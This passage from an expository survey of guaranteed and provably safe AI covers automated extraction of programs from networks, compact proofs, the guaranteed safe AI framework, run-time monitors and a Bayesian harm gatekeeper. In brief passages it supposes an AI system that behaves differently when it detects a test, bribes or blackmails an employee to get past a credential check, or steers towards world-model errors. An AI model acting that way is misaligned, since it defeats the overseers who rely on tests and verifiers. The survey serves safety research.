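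One way to get such software is to ask the AI system to write down what it knows. People can do this for some of their skills, but Tegmark and Omohundro fear that an AI system may manage it only once it reaches the level of AGI, which may be too late. The alternative is to give a different AI system full access to the network and let it work out the network's algorithm. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, have so far done this mostly by hand and for small networks.

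Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the process for simple tasks. Tegmark is a co-author and had shown an early result in his December talk. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one element at a time and carry information forward in a few numbers called the hidden state. It works as follows:

1. Train networks of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest one found with perfect test accuracy.
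2. Rewrite the network's numbers in a simpler form that leaves its behaviour almost unchanged.
3. Group similar hidden states together and label each group with bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a table that gives the next state for each state and input.
4. Search for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and put it into a Python program.

After the network learned to add two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four tight groups, one for each combination of the digit to output and the digit to carry. The resulting program outputs 1 if an odd number of the three incoming bits (one from each number plus the carry) are 1, and it carries 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 and 1, it takes the last digits, 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again, giving 100, which is 4 in binary. Nobody had given the network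 this method, which is the one that schools teach.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading language model, did not. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. The comparison was uneven, because Michaud and colleagues discarded any task that their networks had failed to learn perfectly. They gave GPT-4 Turbo only two lists of ten numbers, an input and its output, and three attempts. Language models have also improved enormously since then. Still, the experiment shows that a computer can sometimes recover an exact algorithm from a network without human help.

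MIPS could not extract programs for finding the largest number so far or for adding in base 3. In some networks, noise put a few wrong entries into the table, so no short formula fitted it. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, which the method cannot turn into whole numbers. That limitation would be a serious obstacle for tasks such as vision. Even the programs that MIPS did extract can be strange. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number, and reports 884 minus the result, which is correct, but a reader has to work out why.

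Formal verification played only a small part. Michaud and colleagues translated the addition program by hand into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and added the conditions that the verifier needed. Dafny then confirmed that the program adds correctly. They describe the proof as covering any binary numbers, but the code fixes the length at ten bits, so a computer could test all $2^{20}$, or about a million, pairs. The proof demonstrates the workflow on a task whose specification everybody already knows.

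### Proving how well a network performs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the network and proved results about its performance directly. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

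The simplest way to prove this accuracy is to run the network on every list. That is possible here, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length, so Gross and colleagues studied how the networks worked. Each network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, almost regardless of the order of the numbers, and then copies the number it attends to most.

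This allowed a shorter proof. For the list 10, 25, 40, 31, the proof checks only simpler lists that keep 40 as the maximum and 31 in last place, and fill the other places with only one further value, such as 10 or 25. Because of how a transformer mixes what it attends to, a network that gets all these simpler lists right must also get the original right. The number of combinations to check is now on the order of 64 cubed, even if the lists get longer.

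The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. The table gives four of them, with averages over all 151 networks.

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Simplify further, with a careful estimate of errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify further, with a cruder estimate | 2 million | 34.9% |

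Checking the simpler lists cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Cutting the work further makes the guarantee much weaker. The networks are as accurate as before, but the proof has to assume the worst case for everything it does not explain.

This is the main obstacle to larger networks. Suppose a calculation contains 10,000 independent errors, each +1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so their sum is typically around 100. A proof that doesn't account for how they combine must allow for a total of 10,000. In a network with many layers, these worst-case estimates can compound until the guaranteed accuracy is close to zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

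This result also doesn't suit the adversary that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind. With a guarantee of 95.31%, the network could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the possible lists. That may be acceptable if lists arrive at random, but an attacker would choose a list on which the network fails.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations of networks. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for comparing such explanations, treats compact proofs as a test that can be applied to any account of a network's mechanism. A better account should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Wu and colleagues found this pattern in networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract multiplication.

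A person still had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate that step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of the first one as a combination of "features", ideally patterns that people can understand. The proof follows these features through the layers and keeps track of how far the description can be from the real activity. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the error after layer $l$, then

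$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify an error and $\delta_l$ is the new error that it adds. If $K_l$ were 5 in every layer, four layers would magnify an early error 625 times.

The procedure is general, but the researchers tried it on a model that is tiny by current standards, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of one type, but still none for the whole model. Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy.

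Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved a different property, that a circuit's outputs stay close to those of the full network. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Interpretability researchers usually confirm a circuit on sample inputs, but a slight change to an input may be enough to make the circuit and the network disagree. Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network with a shared input, then use an existing verifier to check whether their outputs can ever differ by more than a set amount within a region around the samples. If they cannot, the result holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in that region.

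They also search for circuits with no unnecessary parts, which takes more than testing each part separately. Suppose a circuit combines $x_2$ and two copies of $x_1$ so that equal bits cancel. Removing either copy of $x_1$ alone gives the wrong answer, so every part looks essential, but removing both leaves $x_2$, which is right. The experiments used standard vision networks from verification research. They guarantee that the circuit matches the network near the chosen images, which would hold even if the network got all of those images wrong.

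None of this comes close to extracting the algorithms of a leading AI model. In *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk under the same title, Tegmark (2025) still proposed using powerful networks for learning and deploying only verified code. He conjectured that more intelligent networks can turn a larger share of their knowledge into code. This would fit the pattern that people can write down some of what they know while cats can write down none. The pattern might continue, but two data points are weak evidence. Much of his recent work has moved to programs that AI writes from a specification.

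### The argument for "only"

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that no other approach will work. This is a different result from the incompleteness theorem, which causes problems for self-improving agents. The completeness theorem states that anything true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro note that computers have a finite number of states, and reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

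If a finite machine is described exactly and no proof of its safety exists, it can reach an unsafe state, because one could in principle prove it safe by checking every state it can reach. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states, and the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find or store. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that the system is unsafe.

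The step from "some violation" to "a powerful AGI may well find it" is weaker. For example, a computer might unlock for anyone who enters its random 128-bit key. An intruder could guess the key, so the computer cannot be proven perfectly safe. But trying all the keys would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses per second, so the computer is still safe from guessing in practice. A proof could instead limit the probability of a break-in, but it would need an assumption about the attacker's computing power. For most encryption, it would also need the unproven assumption that some mathematical problem is hard.

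The completeness theorem supports a narrower claim, that only a proof can give certainty. It does not imply that people will lose control of every system that lacks a proof. The case for building everything on proofs also depends on what proofs can do in practice.

### Does a proof bind every adversary?

Tegmark and Omohundro are right that proofs differ from training and testing, because no system, however intelligent, can make a false theorem true. If the proof checker is sound, a proof is as strong a defence as computer science can offer.

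An intelligent adversary would attack the theorem's assumptions rather than the theorem itself. False assumptions caused most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems, even without an adversary. For physical devices, the assumptions include a theory of the physical world. Ben Goertzel, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, doubted years earlier that a proof of safety would stay relevant once physicists revised their theories. A more ordinary failure seems more likely, such as an attacker heating or blinding a sensor.

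Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can destroy any device, and they want the network as a whole to survive such losses. The premise that greater intelligence gives no advantage against a proof therefore holds for attacks that the model covers. For other attacks, a more intelligent adversary has the same advantage against a proof as against a test, although a proof gives the defenders a list of assumptions to guard.

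### Can people specify what they need?

Some safety properties can be specified precisely. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials, and they recommend starting with such problems. Solving them would greatly improve cybersecurity, even if nobody ever defines "do not harm humans". Detailed manuals already contain the rules for launching nuclear weapons, so a specification writer could start from those.

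Even the easy example is incomplete, because an AI system could bribe or blackmail an employee into entering a valid password, which would satisfy the specification and still let the intruder in. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AGI could manipulate people in this way, and they want contracts that no small group can override. Such contracts would help, but each repair adds conditions that somebody has to get right.

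The virus example needs a much fuller specification. A rule against a list of known dangerous sequences is easy to state but would miss a new pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro ask for designs that are "provably safe for humans", which requires a formal account of what a molecule does in a human body. Russell and colleagues had pointed out in 2015 that nobody can prove that a specification is the right one. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AGI help people complete the specification, but if the AGI leaves something out and nobody notices, a proof checker will not catch the omission. The premise is therefore strong for access to computers and chips but weak for outcomes such as human safety.

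### Will everyone use such systems?

Tegmark and Omohundro recognize that proofs offer no protection against machines that run code without them. They call for global standards requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to run only proven code. They compare the 2023 world economy, worth about $105 trillion a year, with the value of human survival, and ask whether $1 trillion or even $50 trillion would be too much to spend.

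Their model is the regulation of medicines, where a company must satisfy officials before selling a drug. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds. The comparison is useful politically, but it does not support requiring proofs. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which are tests on a sample of people, and they approve drugs that are known to harm some patients. A law modelled on drug regulation would accept the kind of evidence that the paper treats as inadequate.

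The plan must also allow for training. Tegmark and Omohundro want neural networks to discover new algorithms, and training a network means running it many times before anyone has proved anything about it. A GPU that runs only proven code could not do this. Regulators could exempt some machines, but accidents and thefts would then be most likely there. Alternatively, the proof could cover the training facility and show that nothing leaves it except through a checker. This looks more promising because it resembles the isolation that seL4 provides between programs, but the isolation would have to withstand the most capable network in the facility.

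The amount of agreement needed depends on the device. A few governments control all nuclear weapons, and each would be safer with a better lock even if the others did nothing. DNA machines have many owners, and a customer who is blocked from using one machine can look for another. For GPUs, the scheme would have to include every major manufacturer and deal with the chips already in use, because a copied AI model can run wherever there is enough unrestricted hardware.

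## The guaranteed safe AI framework of 2024

In May 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues published the next large proposal, a position paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It calls for developers to give a limit on the probability that their AI system does something unacceptable, rather than certainty that it won't, along with a proof or similar evidence that others can check. The paper calls this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI. Its 17 authors include Russell and Tegmark from the 2015 agenda, as well as Omohundro, Seshia and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

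The paper's acknowledgements credit the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ben Goldhaber, a co-author, said in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that several authors met there and realised how similar their separate plans had become. According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, the paper came out of a workshop in Berkeley on 19 April 2024. The authors still disagreed about how to build such systems, so they described the parts their plans have in common and graded the different ways of building each part.

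On the same podcast, Nora Ammann, another co-author, compared the aim to bridge building. In the 1870s, she said, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now give a well-calibrated probability that a given bridge will fail under a given load.

### What tests leave open

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a British research programme that Dalrymple directed, discusses two common ways to test AI models. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed list of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst output they can. If a test finds no unsafe answers, that is only weak evidence about how the model would answer other questions. Users also connect models to other software or call them repeatedly in loops, which multiplies the situations that a test would have to cover.

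Showing that failures are rare requires many tests, even when the test cases come from the same source as real use. For a single system, the sample-size formula behind the 2015 agenda's learning bounds reduces to $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. To be 95% confident ($\delta = 0.05$) that a system fails in fewer than one case in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), testers need about 3 million cases without a failure. That may be feasible for software. But Ammann argues that the test cases would not come from the same source as real use, because a deceptive system may behave differently when it detects a test, and a powerful system may change the world so much that old cases no longer represent it.

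*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves how badly tests can do in the worst case. It considers a verifier that can run an agent but cannot look inside it. The proof constructs a safe agent whose run passes through every possible context, meaning everything the agent has in view at one moment. If the verifier skips even one context, somebody could change the agent so that it does harm in that context alone, and the verifier could not tell the two agents apart. With $B+1$ different symbols and room for $L$ of them, the run visits

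$$(B+1)^L + L - 1$$

contexts. For two symbols and a length of 100, this is about $10^{30}$. Real agents are rarely this awkward, so the theorem doesn't show that tests usually miss harmful behaviour. It shows that a method that works for every agent has to use more than tests, for example the agent's code or weights. Reading those makes the problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time.

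*Safeguarded AI* instead calls for a statement that, for every starting condition in an infinite family, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most $p$. The braking proof had this form, with $p = 0$.

### Four symbols and a car

The formal definition in the appendix of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses four symbols. They apply to the braking car as follows:

- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the AI system turns what it observes into actions. The car's policy is to brake fully as soon as an obstacle comes into view.
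- $m$ is the world model, which returns sets of probability distributions over what may happen. The car drives at 10 m/s, an obstacle appears 16 m ahead, the brakes act within 0.5 seconds, and the grip of the road is uncertain.
- $\psi$ is the specification, which assigns a value from 0 to 1. Here it gives 1 if the gap stays above zero and 0 if the car hits the obstacle.
- $V$ is the verifier, which computes the value that the policy achieves in the model or proves a bound on it.

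The car travels up to 5 m before it brakes, which leaves 11 m. To stop within 11 m it has to slow by at least 100/22, or about 4.55 m/s². Suppose the engineers know that the road fails to provide this much grip somewhere between once in 100,000 times and once in 10,000 times, but have no basis for choosing a figure within that range. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, uncertainty to which no single probability can be assigned. The world model represents it with a whole set of distributions, one for each figure in the range, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst of them:

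$$\min_{P \in m(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[\psi] = 1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.9999$$

Here $m(\pi)$ is the set of distributions that results when the policy is in control, and $\mathbb{E}_P[\psi]$ is the average value of $\psi$ under the distribution $P$. Because $\psi$ is either 0 or 1, this average is the probability that the car stops in time. The original braking theorem is the special case in which this probability is 1 under every distribution in $m(\pi)$.

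Whether 0.9999 is good enough is a separate decision. A thousand cars that each meet ten such obstacles a day could have one collision every day. If that is too many, the engineers can change the policy, such as by lowering the car's speed.

$m$ is separate from any model of the world the AI system may have learned, and people can examine it even if the system is an opaque neural network. Ammann compares the arrangement to older proposals for keeping an AI system in a box. Those proposals restricted how a system could affect the world, for instance by only letting it answer questions. In GS AI, the system can propose anything, but a proposal takes effect only after the verifier finds that its probability of harm is below a threshold.

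Developers can verify a system's whole policy once, before they use it, or check each action as the system proposes it. A proof about the whole policy has to cover every situation and usually has to account for the internals of a neural network. Proofs about single actions are much easier, but a self-driving car needs each one within a fraction of a second.

### Six levels of world model

A useful world model has to predict what would happen if the AI system took different actions. Correlations are not enough. Drivers who have their wipers on take longer to stop, but switching off the wipers doesn't shorten the braking distance. A causal model represents rain as the cause of both the wiper use and the longer stops. The paper's scale for world models runs from level 0 to level 5.

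| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | A network trained on recorded driving |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A network that predicts the next camera images |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science | A system that gives enough weight to standard models of tyres |
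| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations for braking with a reviewed range for grip |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A minimum braking force derived from the physics of the brakes |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a sorting method puts any list in order |

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Skalse gave an example of how even level 1 can improve on tests. Suppose developers want a chess program that nobody can beat within a certain number of moves. They could ask strong players to try, but the players might overlook a winning strategy. Or they could train a second network to predict which moves are legal and what each move does to the board. The rules of chess are far simpler than good play, so this network would be easier to train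 and its error rate easier to estimate. The developers could then prove that, under the learned rules, the program cannot lose within that many moves. Skalse admits that the program might steer towards positions where the learned rules are wrong, so the guarantee could fail even if their average error rate is low.

Bengio's plan to learn many possible explanations of the data, each with a probability, fits level 2. Dalrymple's own programme belongs at level 3, since it would have teams of people audit the models that AI helps to write. The audit matters because the AI that writes the model and the AI under examination may have learned from the same data and share the same mistakes. Goldhaber accepted on the podcast that some of their errors would coincide, but answered that people can correct an explicit model.

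A level 4 model may leave out detail, provided it still covers everything that could happen. The braking proof replaced the details of the rubber and the asphalt with a single assumption, that the car slows at 5 m/s² or more. This abstraction is sound if every physically possible motion satisfies the assumption. Anything that holds for all motions in the model then holds for all real ones. On the wet road the abstraction is unsound, because the car can slow at only 2.5 m/s².

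Ammann associates this level with the plans of Tegmark and Omohundro and thinks it may be feasible for tamper-resistant hardware. Different parts of one model can have different levels, so engineers could describe a chip at level 4 and the building around it at level 3. Level 5 is out of reach for almost any physical requirement, because the requirement would be violated in some possible world, such as one where the brakes fail.

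Some environments are easier to describe than a road because people designed them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the three parts of GS AI to AI agents that use software tools. A formal description of what each tool can change serves as the world model, a contract sets the limits, and a checker confirms a proof before it lets an operation run. For example, a contract could forbid any payment that leaves an account overdrawn. The method needs no model of how the agent reasons, but it depends on software that isolates the protected system so that the agent cannot bypass the checker. Progress is slower outside such artificial settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda by an international group of researchers, included world models with formal guarantees but described them as still hard to build.

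### People who might do anything

People's behaviour is the hardest thing to predict on a road. The paper suggests that a world model can treat it as nondeterministic, listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. The guarantee must then hold for every listed possibility. Mitsch and colleagues did this for the pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s. Their theorem holds whether she walks, stands still or runs at the car, and it requires no estimate of how likely each of these is.

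In exchange, the car needs a gap of 20 m instead of 15 m. If the model allowed pedestrians to move at 10 m/s, close to the speed of an Olympic sprinter, the gap would be much larger, and a car on a busy street might never be allowed to move. Ammann describes the same problem for an AI system that screens chemical designs. She could easily write a model so uncertain about toxicity that the system would never approve anything and would therefore be useless. Researchers therefore have to keep learning about people and chemicals to safely rule out possibilities.

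### Specifications and a definition of harm

The scale for specifications runs from level 0, where there is no specification, to level 7, where the specification would cover everything that people might want in any situation. At the levels just above 0, people or trained models judge the system's behaviour, as when raters mark a chatbot's answers. Such judgements can improve the behaviour, but nobody can read them to find out exactly what the system must not do. Higher levels use formal statements that people can audit.

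Many useful specifications are narrow. For example, a developer might require that an AI system never copy itself to an outside computer, or that it send messages only through one channel. Such specifications need only a small world model and, unlike a goal, do not have to rank every possible outcome. But they do not cover most of the ways a system could hurt someone.

For broader requirements, the paper proposes a causal definition of harm. Joseph Halpern, a co-author, had developed such a definition with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler. In simplified form, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than a chosen default, and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

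Suppose a car brakes hard and the seat belt bruises a passenger, and the default is a ride without injury. If the car could otherwise only have hit a wall, braking did not harm him, because the alternative would have hurt him more. If the car could have braked gently two seconds earlier, braking late did harm him. The default is needed for other cases, such as a taxi that drives past a stranger in the rain. The stranger gets wetter than if the taxi had offered him a free ride, but few people would call this harm, because nobody expects a free ride by default.

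This definition handles cases that a simple rule such as "nobody gets a bruise" would get wrong. But someone still has to choose the default and decide how bad each outcome is. The definition also relies on a world model to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and such estimates are harder to check than ordinary predictions.

AI can help people write specifications, although the evidence so far is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found that automatic translation from ordinary language usually produces valid formal statements, but they often have the wrong meaning. Users might then trust a guarantee of something they did not ask for.

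### What the verifier delivers

The verifier scale has 11 levels, from 0 to 10. Level 0 provides no quantitative assurance. The lower levels consist of increasingly thorough tests, and level 10 is a proof that the system always meets its specification in the world model. The levels just below the top concern probabilities, and Dalrymple places his programme's machine-learning work there, at levels 7 to 9. The programme originally sought only sound bounds, but later accepted estimates that are correct only in the long run, provided the method includes adversarial training, an active search for cases where the system fails.

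A sound bound on the failure rate is never too low. If the verifier proves that the car fails at most once in 10,000 times, the true rate in the model may be lower but cannot be higher. An estimate that is correct in the long run comes closer to the true rate as the computer does more work, but after any fixed amount of work it may still be too low. This is especially likely if nearly all failures come from one rare combination, such as low sun on a wet road, that the computer has not yet tried. Adversarial training makes it more likely that the computer finds this combination early.

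A high level on one scale cannot make up for a low level on another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator gives certainty only about the simulator, which may represent the road inaccurately. The paper places today's large AI models low on its scales because they have no separate world model, their specification is largely implicit in human feedback, and their developers check them mainly by testing.

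One commenter in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* found the scales useful for comparing research plans but, in a deliberately harsh summary, called the paper a reformulation of the problem. The criticism is partly fair, because a list of levels does not include a method for reaching them. However, the scales make vague claims of safety easier to examine, because a company that announces a "proven safe" system has to state which world model and specification it used.

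### An autonomous vehicle

The paper uses an autonomous vehicle as one of its examples, and Goldhaber and Ammann discussed a similar case with Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution. In Labenz's version, a neural network receives images from eight cameras, the car's position and a map, and controls the steering, acceleration and braking. It learned to do this from recorded driving, and nobody knows exactly how it works.

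The world model uses ordinary mechanics to describe the position, mass and motion of the car and nearby objects. For a guarantee about the real car, the model must also include the sensors, because the network may fail to notice a person. Suppose the vision system misses an obstacle at most 1 time in 10,000 and, as before, the road is too slippery at most 1 time in 10,000. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum, 2 in 10,000, even if the two problems tend to occur together, for instance in heavy rain. The guarantee for the whole car is therefore 0.9998.

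The specification forbids collisions and could also limit sudden changes of speed, so that passengers stay in their seats. Traffic rules are harder to specify. Goldhaber gives the example of a double yellow line, which a car should normally not cross but should cross to avoid a person in the road. A formal rule has to include this exception and many others. The specification should also cover which option to choose when every option hurts somebody, but the paper does not say which choice is right. Ammann sees an advantage in writing such choices down, because the public can debate a written rule and a stated level of risk, whereas now a research team may decide privately that its system is safe enough.

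Labenz suggested that the verifier could simulate each proposed action for a few moments and approve it if nothing goes wrong. Goldhaber called this a good illustration, but a short simulation can end before a crash that the action has made unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s on a dry road with an obstacle 17 m ahead, and the network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second. In the simulation, the car covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s without hitting anything, so the verifier approves. The gap is now 11.75 m, but the car needs 121/10 = 12.1 m to stop from 11 m/s, so a crash is already unavoidable.

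A verifier that used the invariant from the braking proof would have rejected the action, because the formula of Mitsch and colleagues requires a distance of more than 17.35 m before the car may accelerate. The formula tests whether the car can still stop after the action, however far ahead the danger lies. There may be no such simple formula for more complicated situations with several people and cars, in which case the verifier has to search for a proof or accept only a bound on the probability.

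If the verifier rejects the network's action, the car needs an alternative. It can get another proposal from the network, slow down or pull over. These alternatives also need verification, since stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous.

### Monitoring and a backup controller

A guarantee holds only as long as the world behaves as the world model allows. The paper therefore recommends a run-time monitor, like the one Mitsch and colleagues described for robots. If sensor readings contradict the world model, the monitor switches control to a backup controller. The backup is usually simpler and more cautious, and engineers have stronger evidence that it is safe.

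The backup has to take over while it can still succeed, as the braking car shows. Suppose the backup's proof assumes braking of only 2.5 m/s², so that it covers the wet road. From 10 m/s, the car then needs 25 m to stop, including the half-second delay. If the main controller comes within 16 m of an obstacle at that speed, the backup may be unable to stop the car in time. The main controller therefore has to keep a gap of more than 25 m or slow down in advance, even while the road seems dry.

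A car could notice a slippery road earlier by testing its grip with short, gentle braking long before it needs to stop, or by estimating grip from the slight slip of its wheels. Neither method would detect a patch of ice ahead. A power grid or an aircraft in flight may have no equivalent of stopping at the roadside, so engineers have to design a safe state before they can verify a backup that reaches it.

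*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes run-time monitoring as the most mature part of its field and the only part that companies have put into production. The guarantees usually cover only the next one or few actions, like the short simulation of the car. In one study the survey reports, a monitor blocked most unsafe actions by AI agents handling customer transactions, but the agents often still did not finish their tasks safely. The survey calls this problem the verifier tax. For example, an agent that cancels a customer's old booking and is then blocked from making the new one may leave the customer worse off than if it had done nothing.

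### Conceded difficulties

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications are threatened by Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once people or machines try hard to score well on it. For example, a specification might require a car to stay at least one metre from every pedestrian. A planner that searches thousands of routes for the fastest way through a crowd may discover that people jump aside when the car comes within 1.01 m, which the specification allows. A safety specification has some protection because the system gets no reward for exceeding it, but the planner's search for speed still brings the car right up to the limit, where an omission in the rule matters most.

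Stricter rules can close this loophole, but they can also stop the system from doing anything. Engineers can see when the system is too cautious and relax the rules gradually, but they are less likely to notice a harmful plan that the rules allow.

Proofs may also require too much computation. A realistic world model has enormously many states, and a large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers. Gross and colleagues needed millions of calculations to obtain useful guarantees for networks that only find the largest of four numbers. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses the hope that automated provers will reduce the computation needed, and one of its authors, Christian Szegedy, had long worked on training AI to find proofs. Where a full proof remains impractical, developers can use a bound or an estimate instead, which is one reason the framework has several levels. A sceptical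 commenter pointed out that a detailed world model can make the problem worse. If a computer already needs a long time to simulate one future, proving something about all futures is likely to be harder.

The approach also works best for narrow tasks. Ammann would start with areas such as power grids, nuclear plants and code verification, and does not consider it suitable for a general chatbot. No one has a formal model of how a conversation affects the person who reads it. Goldhaber would say it is "not yet" suitable, and he hopes researchers can start with a few well-understood areas and join their models as AI makes modelling easier. Even a narrow system has effects beyond its model, since people work in a power station and its customers react to its prices. Ammann would represent these connections as additional uncertainty, which keeps the guarantee accurate but weakens it.

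## Guarantees in the form of probabilities

A verifier's guarantee holds in the world model, and the model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this with a short calculation. Suppose engineers have proved that a policy meets its specification for $n$ steps in the model, and they have reason to believe that the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the real world, the policy then meets the specification with probability at least

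$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The model is right at all of the first $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and the proof applies as long as the model is right. The real probability of safety may be higher, since many errors in a model are harmless. The table applies the formula to a car that makes ten decisions a second.

| Error rate per step | Steps | Driving time | Guaranteed probability |
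|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 17 minutes | 0.99 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 28 hours | 0.37 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 million | 28 hours | 0.999 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 3.2 years | 0.37 |

To keep the guarantee at 0.999 over a million steps, engineers need an error rate near one in a billion per step. They would need about 3 billion steps without an error to show this with 95% confidence, according to the test formula in the previous section. That is nine and a half years of driving for one car, or three and a half days for a fleet of 1,000. The result would hold only for steps that come from the same source as the tested ones.

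### A planner that finds the model's mistakes

Like Skalse's chess program, a policy may steer towards situations where the model is wrong, so $\varepsilon$ depends on the policy. Suppose a planner compares a million routes, and the model has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rating each one as both very fast and safe. The chance that it misrates at least one route this way is about 63%. A planner that takes the fastest route rated safe will pick a misrated route if there is one, so the error rate for its chosen route is also about 63%, even though exploiting the model is not one of its goals. A more capable planner compares more routes, which raises the error rate.

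The formula is still correct, but engineers cannot take $\varepsilon$ from tests on random routes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for models based on physics. The specification can also require the system to stay in conditions where the theories are known to be accurate. This works if somebody can describe those conditions, for instance as a range of speeds and temperatures. Describing them would be much harder for a model of how people react to an AI system.

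### Averages and worst cases

Engineers can also use several theories of the world instead of one. Under Bayesian uncertainty, they give each theory a prior probability and update it as evidence comes in. The estimate of harm is the average over the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty, as in the previous section's braking example, the estimate uses only the theory that predicts the most harm.

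Suppose a car is deciding whether to cross a bridge at 10 m/s without knowing the state of its surface.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of a crash under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Wet | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| Icy | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 1.4%, while the worst case is 90%. If the limit is 2%, a system that uses the average will allow the crossing, and the car will probably crash if the bridge is icy. A system that uses the worst case will forbid the crossing, even if the probability of ice is one in a billion. A Knightian guarantee doesn't depend on anybody getting the weights right, but a single far-fetched theory in the set can make the system useless.

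### Bengio's cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right. Following whoever predicts the most harm never underestimates it, but that member's theory may be much less plausible than the others. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for a rule between these two extremes.

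Their rule therefore takes plausibility into account. A theory $\tau$ assigns a probability $P_\tau(z)$ to each possible observation $z$. Given independent observations $D$, Bayes' rule gives the theory a probability proportional to its prior times its success in predicting them:

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

Let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm from a proposed action under theory $\tau$. The cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ is the one with the largest product $P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)$. A gatekeeper is a component that lets an AI system's output take effect only if the output passes a check. Here, the gatekeeper blocks the action if $h(\tilde\tau)$ is above a threshold. For the bridge, the cautious theory is ice, so the estimated probability of harm is 90%. If new evidence lowers the probability of ice to 0.1%, the product for ice falls to 0.0009, the wet road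 becomes the cautious theory, and the estimate drops to 5%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this estimate is at least as high as the risk under the true theory $\tau^*$:

$$h(\tau^*) \leq h(\tilde\tau)$$

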